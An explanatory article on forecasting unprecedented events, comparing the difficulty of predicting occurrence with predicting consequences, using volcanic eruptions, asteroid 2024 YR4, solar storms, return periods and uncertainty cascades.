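# Predicting that an unprecedented event will happen and predicting what it will do

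## What can be predicted about an event: occurrence, physical effect and harm

Forecasting rare events means trying to estimate the chance and the effects of things that happen seldom or have never happened, such as very large volcanic eruptions, extreme solar storms and nuclear war. Governments do it to decide what to prepare for, insurers to set prices, and engineers to decide how much a dam or a power grid must withstand. There are few or no past cases, so the usual method of counting how often something has happened helps little.

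Forecasting an unprecedented event involves two questions: whether, when or how often it will happen, and what would follow if it did. People often claim that the second question is harder. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster for the prediction site Metaculus, writes in an essay on extraordinary events that both the likelihood and the effects of something that has never happened before are hard to know. The terms needed to compare the two difficulties come from geology, statistics and the study of disasters.

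### Four questions about one event

Predicting an event can mean predicting whether it will happen, when, how large it will be or what will follow, and the answer to one of these questions may not help with another. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States chose when and where to detonate a new design of hydrogen bomb, so nobody involved doubted whether or when it would happen. Yet the bomb released 2.5 times the energy that its designers expected. De Neufville recounts that the fallout and a shift in the wind exposed people in the Marshall Islands to high levels of radiation.

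An occurrence forecast covers whether, when or how often an event will happen. It must specify a size, because small eruptions are common and huge ones are rare. Geologists and engineers therefore use a return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. The actual intervals vary. If an event with a 100-year return period is equally likely every year, its chance is about 1% a year, and the chance of at least one such event in a given century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

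A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will follow if a particular event happens, leaving open whether it will. For example, "If this Icelandic volcano throws ash ten kilometres up while the wind blows from the north-west, the ash will reach Scotland" can be a good forecast even if the volcano does not erupt for another thousand years.

The consequences of an event include physical effects and harm. Physical effects are changes in nature or machinery, such as ash in the air, a cold summer or a current in a power line. Harm is loss to people, such as deaths, hunger or lost income. Predicting them takes different kinds of expertise. A physicist can work out how far ash will drift without knowing airline schedules, but the cost of that ash depends heavily on them.

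The occurrence forecast and the conditional forecast combine by multiplication:

P(event and consequence) = P(event) × P(consequence | event)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain eruption has a 10% chance of happening in the next century and, if it happens, a 20% chance of being followed by a famine. The chance of both is then 2%. If researchers can only narrow the chance of famine to between 1% and 50%, the chance of both is anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, even if geologists know the 10% exactly.

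The factor spread is the ratio of the highest credible estimate to the lowest, here 50. It can be used to compare uncertainties in different units, such as degrees of cooling and tonnes of grain. When two uncertain estimates are multiplied, their factor spreads multiply too. If the chance of the eruption were itself uncertain between 5% and 20%, a spread of 4, the final answer would range from 0.05% to 10%, a spread of 200. It would be at either end of that range only if both estimates erred in the same direction.

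If an event can cause harm only through one physical effect, the probability of harm is P(event) × P(effect | event) × P(harm | effect). Uncertainty changes, and usually grows, from one step of this chain to the next, which researchers call a cascade of uncertainty. Because events vary in size, a full calculation repeats the multiplication for each size and adds the results.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

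The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) treats risk as possible loss over a stated period. In its *Disaster risk* (2017), that loss depends on the hazard, which is the dangerous event; exposure, which is the people and things in its path; vulnerability, which is how easily they are damaged; and capacity, which is the means people have to cope. PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk*, from the same office, shortens this to hazard times exposure times vulnerability.

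Multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability to get risk is mostly a figure of speech. Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to risk studies for forecasters, warns against putting numbers into the formula and prefers to call risk a function of its parts, which overlap and affect one another. The formula does correctly imply that there is no risk if any part is zero. For example, an earthquake under an empty desert kills nobody. Cooke's own example is an earthquake that strikes a village of badly built houses. The shaking is the hazard, the village's position in an earthquake zone is the exposure, and the weak walls and lack of a warning system are the vulnerability. If the only granary also collapses, a famine may follow, caused as much by the village having only one granary as by the strength of the shaking.

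The two schemes fit together. The hazard covers the event and much of its physical effect, while exposure and vulnerability determine how much harm that effect causes. Exposure and vulnerability can change a great deal in a few decades even if the hazard stays the same.

### Eyjafjallajökull, 2010

The spring 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull, an ice-capped volcano in southern Iceland, shows that an event's size can be a poor guide to the harm it causes. The volcano had last erupted in 1821–23, and its long unrest before 2010 was well observed. Gylfason, Höskuldsson and colleagues (2012), in *The 2010 Eyjafjallajökull eruption, Iceland*, trace the first signs of moving magma to 1992–94. Deep earthquakes followed in 2009, and from January to March 2010 the volcano's eastern flank swelled rapidly. Lava broke out there on 20 March, with almost no ash and no danger to aircraft. That eruption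 stopped on 12 April. In the early hours of 14 April, after a two-and-a-half-hour swarm of earthquakes, a second eruption began under 200 metres of ice at the summit and lasted 39 days.

The Eyjafjallajökull eruption was modest. Gylfason and colleagues estimate that it threw out 0.27 cubic kilometres of tephra (ash and rock fragments), equivalent to 0.18 cubic kilometres of solid rock. They rate it 3 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, which runs from 0 to 8, with each step above 2 representing about ten times as much material. Other volcanologists rate it 4, the usual rating for that volume of tephra. Either way, it was far smaller than a supereruption, which releases at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of magma, more than five thousand times as much.

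But the ash was unusually fine, and the wind blew from the north-west, towards Europe. Aviation authorities closed airspace country by country. There were 27% fewer flights on 15 April than the week before, and by 18 April airlines had cancelled 80% of flights. Traffic was close to normal again on 22 April. *The Economic Impacts of Air Travel Restrictions Due to Volcanic Ash* (Oxford Economics, 2010), a study that the aircraft maker Airbus paid for, reports that traffic fell by 53%, or more than 100,000 flights, over the seven days from 15 to 21 April.

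Estimates of the cost depend on what they include. IATA, the airlines' trade association, put the airlines' lost revenue at 1.7 billion dollars in *The Impact of Eyjafjallajokull's Volcanic Ash Plume* (2010), and called that figure conservative. Oxford Economics tried to trace the losses through the whole world economy and arrived at 4.7 billion dollars of lost output for the first week, or 5.0 billion up to 24 May. It counted seven million stranded or grounded passengers, while the European Commission counted ten million. Some of the losses fell far from Iceland. Kenyan growers' cut flowers and green beans rotted, and BMW and Nissan suspended production at some car plants because they lacked parts that normally came by air.

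Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021), in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, call the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland the most costly on record. They put its losses at $5 billion, compared with $374 million for the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which they estimate was a hundred times larger. The comparison is rough, since the 2010 figure includes knock-on losses around the world and neither figure counts deaths. They attribute the difference to exposure, because trade and transport are now concentrated in a few places, some of them close to volcanoes of moderate size.

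The disruption in 2010 was worse because international guidance at the time required pilots to avoid ash at any concentration. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *A history of ash and aviation* explains that this rule caused little disruption while ash clouds mostly drifted through quiet airspace, but in 2010 the ash reached some of the busiest airspace in the world. Regulators then changed the rule. When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011, its plume rose about 17 kilometres, compared with 9 or 10 for Eyjafjallajökull. Airports in Scotland and northern England cancelled flights, but London's airports, which would have closed under the old rule, stayed open. *Grímsvötn 2011 (Part 2)* credits the new rule with much of the reduction in disruption. The harm from the ash therefore depended partly on aviation rules, which no study of the volcano could have revealed.

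The harm was also foreseeable. British ministers had received warnings about Icelandic ash and in 2009 dropped it from their assessment of major risks, according to The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*, which reported a parliamentary committee's findings.

### Three senses of "unprecedented"

News reports called the 2010 shutdown of European airspace unprecedented. Calling an event unprecedented means little unless we know whether its size, its kind, or the society it struck was new. The Eyjafjallajökull eruption that caused the shutdown was of a familiar kind, and many recorded eruptions had been larger, but volcanic ash had never before spread over a continent that depended on jet aircraft.

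The first test of a nuclear weapon, in 1945, was unprecedented in kind. Its designers had only calculation to tell them whether the heat might set off a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the air. A supereruption would be unprecedented in size if we count only eruptions in written records. The largest of these, such as Tambora's in 1815, rate 7 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, but geologists have found the deposits of bigger ones. A supereruption would also strike a society unlike any that one has struck before. When an event has precedents for its size and kind but none for the society it strikes, forecasters can be well informed about its occurrence and physical effects but poorly informed about the harm it would do.

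### Which past cases count

When an event has precedents, a forecaster can estimate its probability from a set of past cases, called the reference class. Every event belongs to many such classes, and the estimate depends on which one the forecaster chooses. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation. Jolie also belonged to other groups, defined by age, family history or lifestyle, and a doctor who used statistics for one of those groups could have given a different figure without miscalculating.

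Someone estimating in 2009 the yearly chance that Icelandic ash would close Europe's airspace would have faced the same difficulty. Eyjafjallajökull had two known explosive eruptions in the previous thousand years, or about 0.2% a year. The rate for all Iceland's volcanoes together was at least ten times that, since Katla erupted explosively in 1918 and Hekla in 1947. But most of those eruptions came before there was much air traffic, and no past ash cloud had shut down most of Europe's flights. For such cases, De Neufville advises comparing the event with similar, more routine ones anyway, and trusting the comparison less when the events are less alike.

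### Chance, ignorance and the wrong model

A probability can express different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation, such as the next throw of a fair die, which a person cannot predict even when they know everything relevant about the die. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that better information would reduce, such as not knowing how much magma lies under a volcano.

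Whether uncertainty comes from chance or from missing knowledge depends on what the forecaster knows. Höltgen's example is roulette, which looks like pure chance until someone measures the wheel. In the 1960s the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that measured it, and used the device in casinos to predict outcomes better than the odds allowed. Similarly, nobody in 2009 could have known which way the wind over Iceland would blow on 14 April 2010, but a weather forecaster could predict it a day or two beforehand.

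Höltgen concludes that every probability, even the one-in-six chance of rolling a given number on a die, depends on a model, meaning a choice about what to take into account and how to turn it into a number. Forecasters can test that choice by checking calibration, which means that about 60 of every 100 events they put at 60% should happen. This test needs many events, and supereruptions are too rare for a forecaster to see 100 of them in a lifetime.

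Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model is right, not about the numbers that go into it. It is a form of ignorance, but more precise measurements of those numbers do not remove it. The physicists behind Castle Bravo assumed that only one form of lithium in the bomb, lithium-6, would add to the explosion, but lithium-7 reacted as well. Measuring the lithium-6 more precisely would have left their prediction wrong by the same factor of 2.5, and they could not have detected the mistake from the margin of error on their figures.

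### Three hazards

Most of the evidence in the following sections concerns three hazards. Each could, at its worst, be a global catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of severe harm to people worldwide.

Climate change is the warming of the planet, mainly by carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas. It is already under way, so the uncertainty is about how much the planet will warm and how much that will harm people.

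Supereruptions could cover whole continents in ash, according to the 2026 review *No Place to Hide*. They would also put sulphur high into the atmosphere, where it would dim sunlight and cool the climate for years. The main uncertainty is how much food the world would lose during those years.

Geomagnetic storms are disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field caused by material that the Sun ejects. Strong storms drive currents through long power lines. Experts disagree about whether an extreme one would black out large regions for hours or for months.

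## The argument that consequences are harder to predict than occurrence

To assess the claim that consequences are harder to predict than occurrence, we need a measure of difficulty. One measure is the size of the error, given as a factor spread. Another is skill, meaning how much better a forecast does than the base rate, which is the frequency in past records. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) gives the example of a detailed weather forecast for this date next year. A computer can produce one, but it contains less information than a list of past temperatures for the time of year, so it has no skill even if it turns out to be only a few degrees wrong.

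Difficulty can also mean that experts disagree widely, although experts who share a model may agree and still be wrong. Or it can mean that nobody can check the forecast. After ten years, we can check a forecast that an event would happen within the decade, but we can check a forecast of its effects only if it happens.

The argument has five premises: records show how often events happened but rarely what they did to people; consequences come at the end of several uncertain steps; researchers must apply models to conditions in which they haven't tested them; the society that the event would strike differs from past societies; and people's reactions change the consequences. Each premise is true of some hazards and false of others.

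### Traces of events and traces of harm

Craters, ash layers and the chemical traces of solar storms in old ice and wood survive for thousands of years, so researchers can count them and divide by the length of the record to get a rate. Harm to people leaves fewer traces. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, points out that an early epidemic could have killed an isolated group without leaving clear archaeological evidence. Baum finds a similar gap in research on present-day risks. Volcanologists have estimated how often supereruptions happen, but nobody had studied how large an eruption would have to be to make civilisation collapse. Astronomers have found about 90% of the large asteroids that pass near Earth, but few researchers have studied closely how a collision with one would affect society.

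A short list of past events makes the rate uncertain too. If a complete record contains four events of a certain size, chance alone leaves a 95% confidence range of about 1.1 to 10.2 for the true average over a period of that length, a ninefold spread. Researchers can also study consequences in parts, which they cannot do with rates. Geologists cannot produce more supereruptions to count, but engineers learned from nuclear tests how much blast pressure shatters a window or flattens a house.

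Smaller events also help predict the consequences of an unprecedented one. In 2013 a meteor about 20 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia with the energy of roughly half a megaton of TNT. It damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025). The lack of records matters most when the harm would come from something that has not happened in any test or smaller event, such as harvests failing on several continents at once.

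### Uncertainty along a chain of steps

A geologist can estimate how often eruptions happen in one step, by counting past ones. To forecast the famine after an eruption, researchers must estimate the sulphur released, the cooling, the lost harvests and the response of food markets, each of which they may get wrong. Smith, Wilby and colleagues (2018), in *Navigating Cascades of Uncertainty*, trace the idea of a cascade of uncertainty to the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who drew it in 1983 as an "uncertainty explosion". In their example, a researcher chooses a scenario of future emissions, then a climate model, then values for its parameters, and finally a model of crops or rivers. Each choice widens the range of plausible results. *Mind the hubris* (2022) describes the same growth in uncertainty when researchers extend models of polluted groundwater to crops and then to people's health.

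How fast the uncertainty grows depends on how the errors combine. Suppose a chain has three steps that multiply together, and the estimate for each step could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way. The true value of each then lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. To find the combined error, we take the logarithm of each factor, square the logarithms, add them, and take the square root:

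combined factor = exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 3)²)) = 3^√3 ≈ 6.7

If all three errors go in the same direction, nothing cancels:

combined factor = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

Errors move together when several steps rest on the same mistaken assumption, or when a cautious analyst chooses the worst credible value at every step. If each step is off by a factor of three, three such steps produce a total error of a factor of 27. With independent errors, it would typically take nine steps to reach that total.

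A long chain is not always much more uncertain than a short one, because the most uncertain step dominates when errors are independent. If three steps are uncertain by factors of 10, 2 and 2, their combined uncertainty is a factor of about 12, hardly more than that of the first step alone. It therefore matters which step contributes most, a question that Climate Lab Book's *The cascade of uncertainty in climate projections* raises about climate forecasts.

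Some steps reduce the uncertainty from earlier steps. If an effect grows as the square root of its cause, an error of a factor of 3 in the cause becomes an error of only √3, or about 1.7, in the effect. More generally, if an effect is proportional to its cause raised to the power k, an error of a factor F in the cause becomes F^k in the effect, which is smaller if k is less than 1 and larger if k is more than 1. The step also adds uncertainty of its own. If that is another independent factor of 3, the total after the square-root step is about 3.4, compared with 4.7 if the effect were directly proportional to the cause.

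In predicting asteroid damage, uncertainty can grow at one step and shrink at the next. *Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment* (Wheeler, 2025) describes a NASA exercise about an invented asteroid between 50 and 280 metres across, a 5.6-fold range. Mass grows as the cube of diameter, and the estimated energy ran from 3 to 720 megatons, a 240-fold range. But the radius of a blast grows only as about the cube root of its energy, which would reduce the range to about 6-fold. The reduction may be greater still, as Wheeler (2024) found that larger energies can cause only a small increase in blast damage because the asteroid bursts too low for the blast to reach the widest area.

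Predicting whether an event will happen can also require reasoning through a chain of steps. An insurer with fifty years of hurricane claims can estimate next year's losses without modelling the wind, but someone estimating the chance of a nuclear war has no such record and must think through a crisis, a misjudgement and an order to launch.

### Models outside their tested range

When no records cover an event, researchers turn to models. The climate researcher Thompson and the mathematician Smith call an imaginary world in which people know their models and the flaws in them perfectly "model-land". They worry that forecasters apply probabilities that hold in model-land to the real world.

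The danger depends on whether anyone can test the model. In what Thompson and Smith call weather-like tasks, forecasters can repeatedly compare a model's predictions with what happened. A weather service that runs a model every six hours for five years gets more than 7,000 forecasts to check. In climate-like tasks, there may be only one forecast, or the system may change too much before the question comes up again. One example is predicting how the euro would respond if Greece left the eurozone.

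An untested model may leave out something important, which can lead to what Thompson and Smith call a "Big Surprise". Before the crisis of 2007–08, many central banks used economic models that had no financial sector. A banking collapse may have been impossible in those models, however many times economists ran them. Small mistakes in a model's equations can also grow over time, which Thompson and Smith call the Hawkmoth Effect. It resembles the Butterfly Effect, in which small errors in the starting conditions grow. Forecasters can deal with uncertain starting conditions by running a model many times from slightly different starts, but this does not help if the equations are wrong. Even so, an imperfect model can give useful forecasts for a long time, and forecasters cannot use the Hawkmoth Effect to predict when a particular model will fail.

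The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, explicitly allowed for such mistakes in 2013. Its climate models gave a range for the temperature in 2100 that should have had a 90% chance of containing the real value, but its experts put the chance at only about two-thirds. That raised the probability of a result outside the range from 10% to about 33%. Thompson and Smith approve of this correction, and note that it matters more than much of the careful work behind the original range.

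All of this applies to predicting occurrence as well as consequences. The rate of supereruptions is also a climate-like quantity. Forecasters of drifting volcanic ash, however, predict a consequence and can check their models against new eruptions every year. Well-tested physics can also hold far outside the conditions where it was first tested. The lack of a test counts against a forecast, whether it predicts a rate or an effect.

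### A society that no past event has struck

Some researchers have argued that natural hazards pose little danger to humanity because our species has survived them for about 200,000 years. Baum sets out the reasoning with a formula for the yearly probability of something that has not happened in n years:

P = 1/(3n)

For 200,000 years this gives about 0.0002% a year, or roughly 0.2% every thousand years. Baum also cites a 2019 calculation by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the upper limit on natural extinction risk at about 0.007% a year. People can do this calculation only if their ancestors survived, which could bias the result, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that correcting for this made little difference.

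The formula assumes that the risk has stayed constant. Baum accepts that asteroids and eruptions probably occur as often as they always have, but argues that the society they strike has changed. Moderate solar storms did practically no harm before people had electrical technology. A future population without subsistence farmers might die out in a collapse that earlier people would have survived. The formula also concerns extinction, but civilisation might collapse without everyone dying, and it is only about 10,000 years old. If we apply the formula to a 10,000-year record, it gives 0.003% a year, twenty times the figure for extinction. The figure is higher mostly because there is less evidence, since the formula gives a larger probability for any shorter record. Baum concludes that human survival over 200,000 years is little guide to how well modern civilisation would withstand a global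 catastrophe.

The survival record is still good evidence about hazards that would kill everyone whatever people did, and Baum accepts this for nearby exploding stars. A new society may also be tougher than an old one. Baum notes that modern medicine makes epidemics less severe, while travel and crowded cities spread them faster, so the record could overstate or understate the danger to a modern society.

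Forecasters also have some evidence of how modern society handles a worldwide shock. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, put deaths from COVID-19 at between 6 and 20 million, around 0.1% of the world's population. The pandemic was at least a hundred times smaller than what they count as a global catastrophe, but it showed how present-day hospitals, trade and governments respond.

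### People who react

A geologist's forecast does not affect the volcano, but it changes how people behave. A forecast of harm can even turn out wrong because it led people to prepare. People also respond to the event itself. After Eyjafjallajökull erupted, for example, regulators changed the rule on flying through ash.

People can also turn a harmless event into a dangerous one. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with an American missile-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack. Baum counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space hit the atmosphere and prompted some kind of military reaction. If one of these had started a nuclear war, the number of deaths would have depended very little on the size of the object.

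But people's decisions also cause many events. Physicists can calculate the blast from a particular warhead much more accurately than anyone can predict whether a government will launch it. Some reactions are also fairly predictable. The START Network, a group of aid organisations, decides within 72 hours of an alert whether to release money. A forecaster who knows this procedure can allow for it.

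### When the outcome is easier to call than the event

Even if all five premises hold, a simple question about the consequences can be answered with more certainty than whether the event will happen. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening and, if it does, a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that nothing else could cause. With only these numbers, any prediction of whether the event will happen has a 50% chance of being right. But the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%, so the prediction "no catastrophe" has a 99.5% chance of being right. Even if the 1% could really be anything from 0.1% to 10%, that prediction would still have at least a 95% chance of being right.

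A forecaster can get this accuracy by always saying no, which takes no skill and misses every catastrophe. The hundredfold range in the probability matters more for deciding how much to spend on protection. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, a probability between 0.05% and 5% means between 500 and 50,000 expected deaths.

### Asteroids

Astronomers can compute where a known asteroid will be years ahead, but the consequences of an impact remain uncertain. On 27 December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid that seemed to have a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. According to Borzych, the estimated chance rose to 3.1% on 18 February 2025. By the end of the month, NASA had cut the estimate to 0.004%.

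The probability rose because new observations had narrowed the range of the asteroid's possible paths, not because the asteroid had become more dangerous. An impact probability is roughly the share of those paths that hit Earth. While Earth is still within the range, it takes up a growing share as the range narrows, so the probability climbs. Once the observations exclude Earth, the probability drops almost to zero. In January, Davide Farnocchia, an orbit specialist at NASA, had calculated a 70% chance that the figure would pass 1%.

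Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032 when astronomers observed it again in February 2026. It was too faint for any telescope on the ground, so they used the James Webb Space Telescope, and they found it close to where the earlier orbit had predicted. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new observations reduced the uncertainty in the prediction by a factor of 32. The asteroid is now predicted to pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800, and the time of closest approach is known to within 50 seconds, more than six years beforehand. NASA attributes the improvement to precise measurements and an observation period almost twice as long. Gravity explains nearly all of the asteroid's motion, and the slight push from the heat it gives off added only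 5% to the uncertainty.

The consequences of an impact were less certain. NASA first estimated that 2024 YR4 was 40 to 90 metres across, and the Webb telescope narrowed this to between 53 and 67 metres. Since volume grows as the cube of diameter, the asteroid's largest possible volume fell from about 11 times the smallest to about twice the smallest, but its density and strength were harder to learn. Wheeler, Coates and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introduction to Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment* that the possible impact area shrinks as an asteroid approaches, while the range of possible damage may stay wide until it hits.

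In the exercise with the invented asteroid, the chance of an impact was about 1.6%. Wheeler estimated that an impact would have a 49% chance of harming nobody, because the asteroid might fall in an ocean or on Antarctica. It would have a 10% chance of affecting more than 100,000 people and a 1% chance of affecting more than a million. Much of this range came from not knowing where the asteroid would land. Further tracking would settle that, so it would improve the forecast of harm as well as the forecast of impact.

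*Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) predicted that an impact would cause an explosion of about 6.5 megatons, a crater a kilometre wide and a moonquake of about magnitude 5. It also listed the best times for telescopes to watch. About a month later, new observations showed that the asteroid would not hit the Moon, so nobody will be able to check what the impact would have done.

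Astronomers can compute dates only for asteroids that they have found. For the rest they have a rate, as geologists do for eruptions.

### Where the event ends and the consequence begins

A solar physicist would treat a blackout as a possible consequence of a solar storm, while a hospital manager would treat the blackout as the event and what happens to the patients as the consequence.

Official lists of hazards also count some causes and their consequences as separate hazards. Stauffer and colleagues surveyed experts about 302 hazards that the UN and the International Science Council had catalogued, and identified ten that could grow into a global catastrophe. One of the ten is infrastructure disruption, which a storm, a war or an eruption could cause. The ten also include international armed conflict and the environmental damage that follows from conflict.

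Which forecast looks harder can depend on where we draw the line between an event and its consequences. Suppose we estimate deaths from severe solar storms by multiplying three independent quantities, each uncertain by a factor of 3 either way: the rate of storms, the chance that a storm causes a long blackout, and the number of deaths in a long blackout. If the event is the storm, its occurrence is uncertain by a factor of 3 and its consequences by a factor of 4.7. If the event is a long blackout caused by a storm, its occurrence is uncertain by a factor of 4.7 and its consequences by a factor of 3. The estimate of deaths from storms is uncertain by a factor of 6.7 in both cases.

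Changing which event is being predicted can also change what evidence is useful. Power companies keep records of blackouts, which have many causes besides solar storms. Someone who wants to know how often a city will lose power for a day may be able to count past cases instead of modeling solar storms.

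## How often supereruptions and extreme solar storms happen

No living person has seen a supereruption, and the last magnetic storm that rivalled the strongest on record struck in 1921. Researchers estimate how often such events happen by counting the traces of past ones or by extrapolating from smaller events that instruments have measured. Neither method can show when the next one will happen.

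### From a rate to a probability

Most estimates assume that events happen at random, at a constant average rate, and that one event does not make the next more or less likely. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. If R is the return period, the chance of at least one event in the next T years is:

P(at least one in T years) = 1 − exp(−T/R)

This formula extends the earlier calculation for a 100-year event, 1 − 0.99^100, by dividing the time into ever shorter steps. Over n steps the chance of no event is (1 − T/(nR))^n, which approaches exp(−T/R) as n grows. An event with a return period of 17,000 years therefore has about a 0.59% chance of happening in the next century. Solving for R gives R = −T / ln(1 − P), so a 12% chance per decade means a return period of about 78 years.

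If events occur at a constant rate, they don't become overdue. With a return period of 17,000 years, the expected wait for the next event is 17,000 years whether the last one happened a year ago or 30,000 years ago.

Forecasters can name a date only when they see warning signs. According to *Four Global Catastrophic Risks*, a year or two of earthquakes, hotter gas vents and swelling ground would probably precede an eruption the size of Tambora's in 1815. But volcanologists would probably know only weeks ahead that the eruption would be very large.

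Forecasters get at most a few days' warning of a major solar storm, and sometimes much less. *Extreme solar events* (Cliver, Schrijver and colleagues, 2022) lists material that crossed from the Sun to the Earth in 14.6 hours in August 1972 and in about 17 hours in September 1859. The strength of the resulting storm depends partly on whether the magnetic field in that material points south. Spacecraft stationed between the Sun and the Earth usually cannot measure this until less than an hour before the material arrives. *The Gannon Storm* (2026), about the storm of May 2024, the strongest in more than 20 years, notes that AI forecasting models struggle with superstorms because their training data contain hardly any.

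### Counting eruptions

Geologists know of fewer eruptions the further back they look, because old deposits erode or get buried under newer rock. *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions* found that many eruptions up to about AD 1 are missing from the record. Dividing the number of known eruptions by the length of the record therefore gives too low a rate.

*The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) uses a database of 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years. For each size class, the team plotted the running total of eruptions against time. The plot is a straight line if eruptions happen at a steady rate and geologists have found them all, so a bend marks the date before which the record is incomplete. The team discarded all eruptions older than the bend, except the very largest, which were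 too few to discard.

They measured size as magnitude, M = log₁₀(erupted mass in kilograms) − 7, so each whole step means ten times as much mass. They counted eruptions of magnitude 8 or more as supereruptions. That threshold equals about 400 cubic kilometres of magma, so eruptions of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres must be rarer than they estimated for supereruptions.

The estimates come from a smooth curve fitted to eruptions of all sizes together, so the many smaller eruptions help determine the rate of the largest. The estimated return period for magnitude 8 is 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000 years. The upper end of that interval is about 9 times the lower end. The ratio is about 3 for magnitude 7, with an interval of 680 to 2,100 years, and 1.5 for magnitude 5, with an interval of 11 to 17 years.

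Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer's 2004 estimate was much longer, between 45,000 and 714,000 years. They based it on 42 eruptions of magnitude 8 or more from the past 36 million years. Rougier and colleagues argue that a record going back that far must miss many eruptions, and that the rate may have changed over millions of years, since some regions went through bursts of very large eruptions.

The newer estimate has weaknesses too. Geologists know of only four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5 in the past 100,000 years, but the smooth curve implies about three times as many. Rougier and colleagues conclude that up to about eight are undiscovered, though geologists may have underestimated the size of some known eruptions. The curve also assumes that the same processes produce large and small eruptions. If supereruptions have a different mechanism, smaller eruptions are little help in estimating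 their rate.

Antarctic ice provides a separate check, because some of the sulphur from large eruptions falls there as sulphate. In *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023) found 678 sulphate peaks in an Antarctic ice core that they attribute to eruptions of about magnitude 6.5 or more. That is 3.4 per thousand years, compared with the Rougier estimate of 2.75 (interval 1.6 to 4.3). The rate was roughly constant over the 200,000 years, as a Poisson process requires.

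The match is worse for larger eruptions. Wolff and colleagues report agreement at magnitude 7 too, but the 75 peaks they count at that level amount to one every 2,700 years, less than half the Rougier rate. Ice cores also cannot identify supereruptions, because eruptions of the same size release different amounts of sulphur. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago had a magnitude of 9.1, but the largest sulphate peak that could have come from it is the sixteenth largest in the core.

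The Daily Mail reported the 17,000-year estimate under a headline about a supereruption being "much closer than we thought". The researchers borrowed the headline for the title of an Imperial College London talk, *Apocalyptic volcanic super eruption that could DESTROY civilisation is much closer*. The higher estimated rate raised the chance of a supereruption in the next century from between 0.01% and 0.2% to about 0.6%, but it was not evidence that one was approaching.

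### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

The fact that humans survived can bias the record of past disasters, as it can bias estimates of extinction risk. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who study risks to humanity, called this bias the "anthropic shadow". Suppose that a certain kind of eruption had a probability P of happening in some past period, and that humans had a probability Q of surviving it. Among all the possible histories that end with people alive to look back, the share that includes the eruption is:

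PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the share is 9%. Survivors would probably find no trace of an eruption and conclude that such eruptions are rarer than they really are. If Q is 90% instead, the share is 47%, and the bias almost disappears.

The bias is therefore serious only for events that would probably have killed everyone. Humans survived Toba, which was larger than most supereruptions, so the bias probably has little effect on the estimated rate of supereruptions. It has practically no effect on the estimated rate of extreme solar storms, which did hardly any harm before people used electricity.

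### What the storm record leaves open

Scientists measure magnetic storms with the Dst index, the average weakening, in nanotesla, of the Earth's magnetic field at four low-latitude observatories. The index is negative during a storm, but this section omits the minus sign for simplicity. The largest storm since the hourly record began in 1957 reached 589 nanotesla in March 1989 and blacked out Quebec.

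The Carrington event of September 1859 is the usual benchmark for an extreme solar storm. It is named after Richard Carrington, the astronomer who saw the solar flare that preceded it. Most studies of how often such storms happen use an estimated strength of 850 for the event, so they have to extrapolate from a record of much weaker storms.

The estimated frequency of extreme solar storms depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly storms become rarer as they get stronger. In an exponential tail, the share of storms above a given level might halve with every 100 nanotesla. In a power law, it might halve every time the level doubles. Of storms above 100 nanotesla, half would then exceed 200 in either case. At 850, the strength of the 1859 storm, the share would be 0.55% with the exponential tail and 11.8% with the power law, a 21-fold difference. A lognormal distribution,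 in which the logarithm of storm strength follows a bell curve, has a tail that eventually becomes thinner than a power law but stays fatter than an exponential one.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set, lets researchers estimate the shape of the tail from the data. Above a high enough threshold, the share of storms that exceed the threshold by more than x usually comes close to:

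(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail behaves like a power law. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential exp(−x/σ). If ξ is negative, storms have a maximum possible strength.

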